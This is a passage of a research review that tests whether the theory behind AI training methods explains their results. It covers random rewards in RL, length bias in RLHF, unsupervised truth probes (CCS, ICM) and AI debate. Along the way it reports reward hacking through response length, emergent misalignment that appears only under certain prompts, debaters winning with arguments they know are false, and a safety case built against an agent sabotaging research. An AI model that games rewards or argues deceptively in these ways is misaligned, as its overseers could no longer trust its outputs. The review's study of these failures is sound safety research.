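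Part of the gain on MATH-500 reflects a low starting point. When Shao and colleagues replaced the model's usual prompt with Latin placeholder text, the model scored 68.8 percent before any training, almost as high as after training with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat format also lowers the untrained model's score, which means that much of the apparent improvement is adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including "Spurious Rewards", with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat prompting the untrained model with a few worked examples.

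A low starting score shows that the model had ability to spare. It doesn't explain how coin flips could bring that ability out.

### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

It is tempting to think that random rewards work because most of the responses they reward happen to be correct. But if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalized ones. Without clipping, the two effects cancel exactly:

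1. The coin flip does not depend on the response.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages in a group sum to zero, and each response has an average advantage of zero over many flips.
3. The update for a token is the advantage multiplied by a direction that depends only on the text and the policy. Since the advantage is independent of that direction, the average update is zero.

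Clipping breaks this cancellation. Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 responses at a time, split them into eight batches, and updated the model once on each batch. By the later batches, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is no longer exactly 1. Clipping removes upward pushes when this ratio is above 1.2 and downward pushes when it is below 0.8. The table shows the push on a token when advantages of +1 and −1 are equally likely.

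| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

On average, clipping pushes a token's probability back towards its old value once it has moved too far. This affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because a probability cannot exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 can grow by a factor of at most 1.18, and the downward push only begins at 1.2, so clipping never pushes it down but still pushes it up if it falls below 0.68. Clipping pushes a token that starts at 0.02 down as soon as it passes 0.024. Random rewards should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

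One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500, and 60.9 percent of those answers were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent, an increase of roughly half the observed gain.

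Shao and colleagues also encouraged the habit directly, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points without training, but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. The difference fits the idea that the result depends on whether a model's habits are useful. A fine-tuned OLMo2 model already wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of its answers with code were right, compared with 40 percent of those without, so strengthening its habit should not help.

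However, code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the box reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward gave as large a gain on MATH-500 as before. Rewarding responses for avoiding repetition also improved the model, so training could strengthen useful behaviors besides writing code.

### Testing the clipping explanation

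The experiments with code show that strengthening a habit can raise the score, but they don't show that clipping strengthens it. To test that, Shao and colleagues trained the model without clipping, either by deleting it from the loss or by using each batch of responses in a single update, which leaves nothing to clip. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average. But the runs with clipping deleted varied widely, and some reached high scores. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, partly because they made only an eighth as many updates. The original version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism open, and the February 2026 revision offers clipping as the explanation.

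Between the two versions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* with the same main settings and found almost the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. If clipping were necessary for the gains, removing it should have eliminated them.

They also argue that the effect of clipping is too small. Clipping was active on no more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this comparison doesn't settle the question, because random pushes partly cancel over many updates, while steady ones add up. If a steady push moves the policy by 1 unit per update and a random push by 17, after $n$ updates the steady push has moved it $n$ units and the random pushes typically $17\sqrt{n}$, so the steady push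 catches up after 289 updates. Real corrections don't all point the same way, so they would take longer, but a small bias can still matter over a long run. The successful runs without clipping are better evidence against the explanation.

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, fell with clipping and rose without it. But lower entropy helps only if the policy settles on correct answers. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose, and in a harder training environment the policy became more certain without becoming more accurate. These results conflict with some researchers' earlier proposal that lower entropy itself improves reasoning because the model commits to the answers it considers most likely.

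### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues propose that the Qwen models' training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

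This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data. To test whether the leak explains the gain from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards produced only marginal, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model, as expected when $J$ is −1.

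The arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than leakage. Its answers are long decimals, and writing Python or recognizing a familiar type of problem may help less. The failure of random rewards on this test is therefore consistent with both explanations, that they strengthen useful habits and that they help the model retrieve memorized answers.

Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain how the model comes to recall memorized answers. These answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. A typical token in their ten-step arithmetic problems has a probability of about 0.5, which clipping does little to raise or lower. If the clipping effect is too weak, their explanation also needs another mechanism. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) identify middle layers of the network that trigger the recall of a memorized solution and later layers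 that adapt to it. This describes how a trained model could recall an answer, but doesn't explain why random updates would favour recall.

### Stronger models and the same coin flips

Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the strength of the model. Random rewards improved a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but not the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They conclude that contamination can't explain the gains, but the comparison doesn't rule it out, because they also found signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base and its teacher. Shao and colleagues did see the small Qwen model improve, though more slowly.

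Their theory measures how much of the push towards correct answers is lost when coin flips replace correct rewards. If $n$ of 16 responses are correct, the average loss is $n(16-n)/16$. This is 4 with 8 correct responses and 1.75 with 14, so a strong model loses less, but a model with only 2 correct responses also loses 1.75. The loss always equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push is zero. The theory can explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why the model improves.

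Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the responses it trains on. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. Each version answered newly generated school arithmetic problems, then both trained on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. The table gives percentages over 16 runs, with gains in percentage points.

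| Answers written by | Version trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the difference can't come from how many correct answers were rewarded by chance. It can't come from memorized answers either, because the problems were new, though the extra text may have familiarized the later version with similar problems.

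The best scores are misleading. The best run scored 80, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained little or lost ground. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. In further experiments on twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

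In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent at any evaluation. The prompts apparently have to evoke the right kind of behaviour, even if they contain no problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) offers a compatible hypothesis, that random rewards can help when all the prompts are of one kind and the model is already likely to answer them correctly.

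Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for the improvement a model can achieve under given training conditions. The term describes the difference between the two versions of OLMo-2 but does not explain it, and they acknowledge that training may simply teach a model to produce answers more reliably. The evidence supports the view that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has, but it is still unclear how random updates do this.

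The rationale for RLVR holds in a narrower form, because rewarding correct answers can teach a model things that random rewards cannot. For the earlier version of OLMo-2, correct rewards produced an average gain of 79.5 points on the new arithmetic problems, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. But a gain on a familiar benchmark doesn't show that the correct rewards taught the model anything that random rewards wouldn't have. A researcher who wants to credit the reward should also train with random rewards, over several runs, and test on new problems.

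### Length as an explanation of RLHF gains

RLHF had already faced a similar challenge. Its rationale is that the reward model learns what people value and the policy then learns to provide it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. When they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, they reproduced most of the improvement over the starting policy, as judged by an automatic evaluator.

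Unlike a coin flip, length helps predict which response an evaluator will prefer. Suppose the longer of two responses wins 65 percent of the time. A rule that always picks the longer one then errs 35 percent of the time in each direction, so its $J$ is 0.3, and the noise theory predicts that training on it will raise the win rate. The result is therefore consistent with policies learning from rewards, but it casts doubt on the claim that they learned the rest of what people value, because a much simpler reward did nearly as well.

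Longer answers may be better, for example when they include an explanation that the user needs. But a policy can always write more, so it can learn to exploit length as an error in the reward, like the word "python" in the arithmetic tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists length bias as a form of reward hacking.

Length-adjusted win rates make it harder for a model to score well by padding its answers, but they don't show why it writes more. The reward model may give higher scores to long answers, or the loss itself may favour them, as GRPO's does for wrong answers because it divides by length. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change the reward and the loss separately and compare answers of equal length.

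## Consistency losses meant to find what a model believes

A model that trains on human ratings can learn to write falsehoods that the raters fail to notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this by looking for the answer to a question in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than in what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. Its rationale is that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features obey. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one.

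### Contrast-consistent search

CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

1. Write each question with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This normalization should remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false.
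4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations of a text into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

With $x^+$ for the "Yes" text and $x^-$ for the "No" text, the loss on one question is

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is for consistency and the second is for confidence. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but the confidence term gives it a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't specify whether a high output means true or false, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on each test set.

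CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 62.8 percent, or 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when asked directly, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered direct accuracy just by being unusual, rather than by leading the model to give answers it internally represented as false.

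### A perfect probe for any feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question has a probe with the lowest possible loss. For the feature "contains a digit", the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 if the question has a digit, and does the reverse if it doesn't.

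| Question | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The probabilities in each row sum to one, and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. But the probe is right only half the time, and swapping "Yes" and "No" doesn't help. A probe for truth would also have a loss of zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor it over this one.

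A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both of a probe's outputs on a question, p, with 1 − p reverses its answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same if the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike, as it does in a corrected version by Farquhar and colleagues. Making this change on a chosen set of questions can therefore turn a probe's answers into any other set of answers without changing the loss.

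These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. A digit in the question appears in both texts of the pair, so a probe that only detected digits would give both texts the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss using digits, a linear probe would need a direction in the activations that represents whether the answer, "Yes" or "No", matches the presence of a digit, and a network might have no such direction.

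### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real data. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many instead identified the appended word perfectly, although others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

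They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character named Alice, who called each review positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her answers on that topic. A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers.

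The team also tried two standard methods without a consistency loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters. Applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair, both methods found "Banana", "Shed" and Alice's explicit opinion, though they were mostly unaffected by her hidden dislike of companies. Without distractions, they did about as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues had already reported 70.1 percent for PCA, only 1.1 points below CCS. The consistency loss can't explain most of CCS's success if methods without it do nearly as well.

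However, PCA isn't entirely free of consistency. If a direction gives the two texts the values $a$ and $b$, PCA looks for a large average of

$$(a-b)^2=a^2+b^2-2ab$$

This is large when both values are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the CCS loss rewards. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this particular loss than against using consistency. It does not support the claim that consistency singles out truth, because one of Alice's opinions can also produce opposite signs.

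### What the two terms do

Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the rationale in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by training probes on Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss alone. They used datasets on which CCS already worked. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
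| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term, which provides the rationale for the method, matters less than the confidence term. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5. Schouten and Bloem ruled out that probe in other ways, and probes trained only on consistency still performed poorly, so the confidence term must do something else. They found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with hardly any variation, every output is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities sum to about one whatever the direction represents.

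On their account, a direction is good if the two activations nearly cancel along it, relative to how much they vary. This post hoc reinterpretation keeps a role for consistency, and one result supports it. When they took the activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA scored 51 to 56 percent on three datasets where the median CCS probe scored 92 to 98 percent. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which evidently did not correspond to truth there, while CCS found a better direction.

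### Normalization and prompts

Whether CCS succeeds also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", the "Yes" texts average zero, so normalization, which subtracts that average, doesn't change their values. If all of the correct answers are "Yes", every "Yes" text has the value 1, and subtracting the average erases the difference between true and false. With 90 percent "Yes", the variance along this direction falls to 36 percent of its value when the answers are balanced.

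*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets and shows that imbalance can make the method fail. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so the method used more supervision than its description suggests.

The prompt also matters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, especially with PCA and k-means. Other models showed less consistent differences. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose the better prompt.

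### Whether more constraints would single out truth

A defender of CCS can accept all this and reply that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. Burns and colleagues suggested adding constraints, and some would work. For example, the probability that two statements are both true can't exceed the probability of either one. This constraint would rule out the digit probe, which gives "Are cats mammals?" a probability of 0 but gives 1 to "Are cats mammals and is 7 a prime number?" because the second question contains a digit.

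The rule would not reject a character with coherent false beliefs, because someone who is wrong about history can still obey every law of probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, since predicting text from the internet requires some knowledge of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Burns has argued that only a few features would pass the tests, so researchers could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few.

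Their experiments don't settle this. They acknowledge that the probe which seemed to track Alice's opinion may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Still, the logical argument doesn't depend on the Alice experiment. Constraints on how beliefs fit together can rule out incoherent candidates, but choosing among the coherent ones requires other information.

### Labels that predict one another

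Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different kind of constraint. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high score

$$\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})\;-\;(\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term, mutual predictability, is high if the pretrained model can infer each label from the others. The second penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a mathematics problem as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, repairs contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to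 avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The Alpaca comparison uses noisy labels from single human annotators. The objectives also don't fully explain the gap between ICM and CCS, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model and CCS trains only a probe. Wen and colleagues then used a reward model trained on ICM labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score from another reward model matched that of an assistant trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

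Wen and colleagues also removed the consistency term. On TruthfulQA this made the results moderately worse. On Alpaca the search nearly always ended with the same label on every example, which is easy to predict but useless. Removing the term often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made such collapses more likely. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that consistency mainly prevents collapse. In CCS, by contrast, the confidence term was meant to prevent a trivial solution and the consistency term was meant to find the truth.

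Mutual predictability doesn't single out truth either, since labels that record whether a question contains a digit are also easy to infer from one another. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would have been consistent and probably easy to predict, so the score alone doesn't determine what the search finds. The search finds concepts that the prompt already makes prominent.

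### Simpler methods with similar results

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM were needed. They first put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. As with random rewards in reinforcement learning, much of the improvement did not require information about the right answers. The examples may simply show the model what the task is.

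A simple method that feeds the model's predictions back as examples for the next round and makes them consistent closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap, without directly maximizing mutual predictability. Besides preventing collapse, the consistency rule amplifies the model's best guess, which helps when that guess is usually right. Suppose two solutions to a problem give the answer 12, with truth scores of 0.5 and −0.2, and a third gives 15, with a score of 0.3. Judged separately, the first and third count as correct. The consistency rule follows the highest score and marks both 12s correct and 15 wrong. This cuts the errors from two to zero if the answer is 12, but raises them from one to three if it is 15.

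In the original TruthfulQA experiment, ICM's consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, so label information leaked into a supposedly unsupervised method. Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy rose by about 10 points with correct labels, but with their simple methods it rose much less or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size.

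*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a new rationale for ICM and related methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats the pretrained model as a prior, which sets how plausible each behaviour is before any labels are used. Maximizing coherence then means choosing the behaviour with the shortest description under that prior, which guards against overfitting. The argument that these methods find the truth now depends on the pretrained model being a good guide to it. If many people share a mistake, a model trained on their text may assign the mistake a higher probability than the truth.

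### Tests with misleading data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to expose such failures. They tested CCS, PCA and the method that feeds predictions back as examples, but not ICM. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted for factual accuracy.

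Imbalance had less regular effects. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, as the normalization calculation predicts. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which it doesn't predict. Canavan and colleagues also added correct labels from an easy task to the CCS loss, but this helped only sometimes.

They attribute the pattern of failures to salience, or how prominent a feature is in the model. Salience explains more of the evidence than consistency does, but they mostly infer a feature's salience from how much it disrupted the method. A better test would measure salience first and then predict which feature a method will find.

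Schouten and Bloem's version of CCS scores every direction by how strongly the two activations in a contrast pair cancel. One direction stood out on datasets where CCS was reliable, and the scores were more evenly spread where it was not. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, two directions stood out. The stronger one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, and the second predicted the correct answers with 70 percent accuracy. Schouten and Bloem had to read examples and check the correct labels to find out what each direction tracked.

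## What these cases imply for alignment methods designed from theory

Schouten and Bloem could find out what each direction tracked because they had correct labels. Developers who train a system to do work that people can't check won't have such labels, and they may hope to rely on a derivation instead. A sceptic can cite the methods examined so far to argue that a derivation can't replace the labels.

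### The sceptical argument

1. A derivation supports a method only if its assumptions hold and the code carries it out faithfully.
2. In several leading methods at least one of these conditions failed, and the methods worked anyway.
3. Success on benchmarks therefore does not confirm a derivation.
4. Claims about safety must cover situations that nobody can test beforehand.
5. So derivations like these give little reason to trust a method in such situations.

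Beating a baseline on a benchmark is some evidence for the rationale behind a method. Suppose the rationale has even odds of being right, and we expect the method to beat its baseline 80 percent of the time if the rationale is right and 60 percent of the time if it is wrong. A win then raises the rationale's probability from 50 to 57 percent. A result expected 80 percent of the time if the rationale is right, but only 10 percent of the time if it is wrong, would raise it to 89 percent. DiscoPOP scored well with no derivation at all, so most benchmark wins are probably closer to the first case.

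Another objection is that the known failures are a biased sample. A paper showing that a famous explanation is wrong attracts more interest than one showing that it is right, so we can't infer from such papers how often derivations fail. Some derivations have also survived scrutiny. DPO's central substitution is sound, and the KL estimate with the correct gradient trained stably. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to choose a set of methods before knowing the results and then test every rationale. But even if only one derivation in ten had a serious fault, that would be too many for a safety claim to rest on a derivation alone.

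### Approximate theories and predicted failures

A theory's assumption can be false but close enough to give useful answers, as when physicists ignore friction. How close it has to be depends on what we want to know. The Bradley–Terry model's probabilities can all be wrong even when it ranks the responses correctly. But when every label looks certain, the KL penalty has no effect at the optimum under the same model, as predicted in the derivation of IPO.

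An idealized derivation deserves some trust outside the tested conditions if we know roughly how far off its assumptions are and how quickly its conclusion becomes less accurate as they fail. Physicists who ignore friction, for example, can estimate how much it would change their answer. Wills and colleagues' bound does something similar for preferences by relating the prediction error to triangle-curl, but nobody has yet measured triangle-curl on real preference data.

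The derivation of IPO shows that theory can predict a failure, and Razin and colleagues' similarity score predicted which preference pairs would cause likelihood displacement. Derivations can therefore be informative about new situations, and the sceptic is wrong if they deny this.

However, warnings are easier to support than assurances, which require ruling out every way a method could fail rather than finding one. Even a correct warning can fail to cover the failure that occurs. For example, the theorem about heavy-tailed rewards did not cover the case in which policies hacked a judge whose scores were bounded.

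### Success without an explanation

Engineers often build things that work before anyone can explain why, and extensive testing is a good reason to rely on a method if people will use it under conditions similar to those tested. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.1 percent, but the test gives no such bound for other kinds of prompts.

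*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured misalignment can depend on the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of such code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, 25 percent were misaligned.

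The researchers found this failure because they suspected that the model's behaviour depended on features of the training data. A theory can thus help developers by suggesting what to test. Some situations that seem untestable can be tested but haven't been yet. However, nobody can directly check how a system behaves on questions that are too hard for any available judge.

### Guarantees need different evidence

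A derivation can serve as a guarantee even if it doesn't explain why the method works on benchmarks. Its conclusion follows if its assumptions hold and the program does what the proof describes. Researchers need to show that the proposed mechanism caused the method's success only when they use the derivation to explain that success.

A good benchmark score is therefore almost irrelevant to a guarantee. Relying on the guarantee requires evidence that its assumptions hold where people will use the system. The guarantee helps if its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion, but it is of little use if checking them requires the same knowledge we lack for checking the conclusion.

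### Debate

Debate is a training method designed around such a guarantee. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about the answer to a question, rewarding the one that a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy even on questions that the judge could not answer alone.

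In their mathematical analysis, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge that checks one agent's answer without a debate can handle only NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

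Suppose Alice states how many primes are below $2^{100}$ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which, Alice splits that half and gives counts for its two parts, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Counting the primes directly could mean checking about $10^{30}$ numbers.

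Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and say that whether lies are harder to defend than to refute is an empirical question. In their experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can detect false statements.

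Perfect play also assumes enormous computing power, because Bob has to know the right count to say which of Alice's is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper gives protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the benefit of examining only one branch.

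### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments revealed another problem with debates that break a question into smaller ones. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes, neither of which the debaters know. Alice claims that $x$ is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that $x$ is not prime. But finding a factor would take far too long, so Bob can't say which of the ten subclaims is false, and Alice can win with a claim that both know is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

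*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

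Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. She can therefore gain little from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who limits her gains while using only moderately more computation than she does.

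An honest Alice needs an additional assumption to win, called stability, which is that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the main claim. If each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the main claim may have at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing, so a small $\rho$ means the argument is stable. Suppose the main claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a $\rho$ of 10, because ten 1 percent risks can add up to 10 percent.

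If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but its protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

With $\rho=4$ and five levels of subclaims, the main theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly only if she can answer the question and all its subclaims for all but about one question in 400,000. Stability must hold just as often, and training must bring both players within about 0.0000024 of their best possible payoff, in a game where the payoff from one round can be as high as 1. The theorem therefore applies to getting a model to report what it already knows, and only after nearly perfect training. Debate may work under much weaker conditions, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

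The limit on Bob's computation also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, $q$, because it contains the factor $2^{3q}$. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat $q$ as a small constant. Their drug example would take a lot of computation if every study were a subclaim in the same round.

An earlier version of the preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. A developer who had relied on the earlier version would have had a faulty guarantee, and no benchmark would have revealed the fault.

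### A safety case with empty boxes

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would need if it relied on debate. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research. The argument has four main claims:

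- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives correct answers most of the time.
- Continued training during use keeps its error rate from rising.
- The agent's surroundings are safe enough that a few errors can't cause a disaster.

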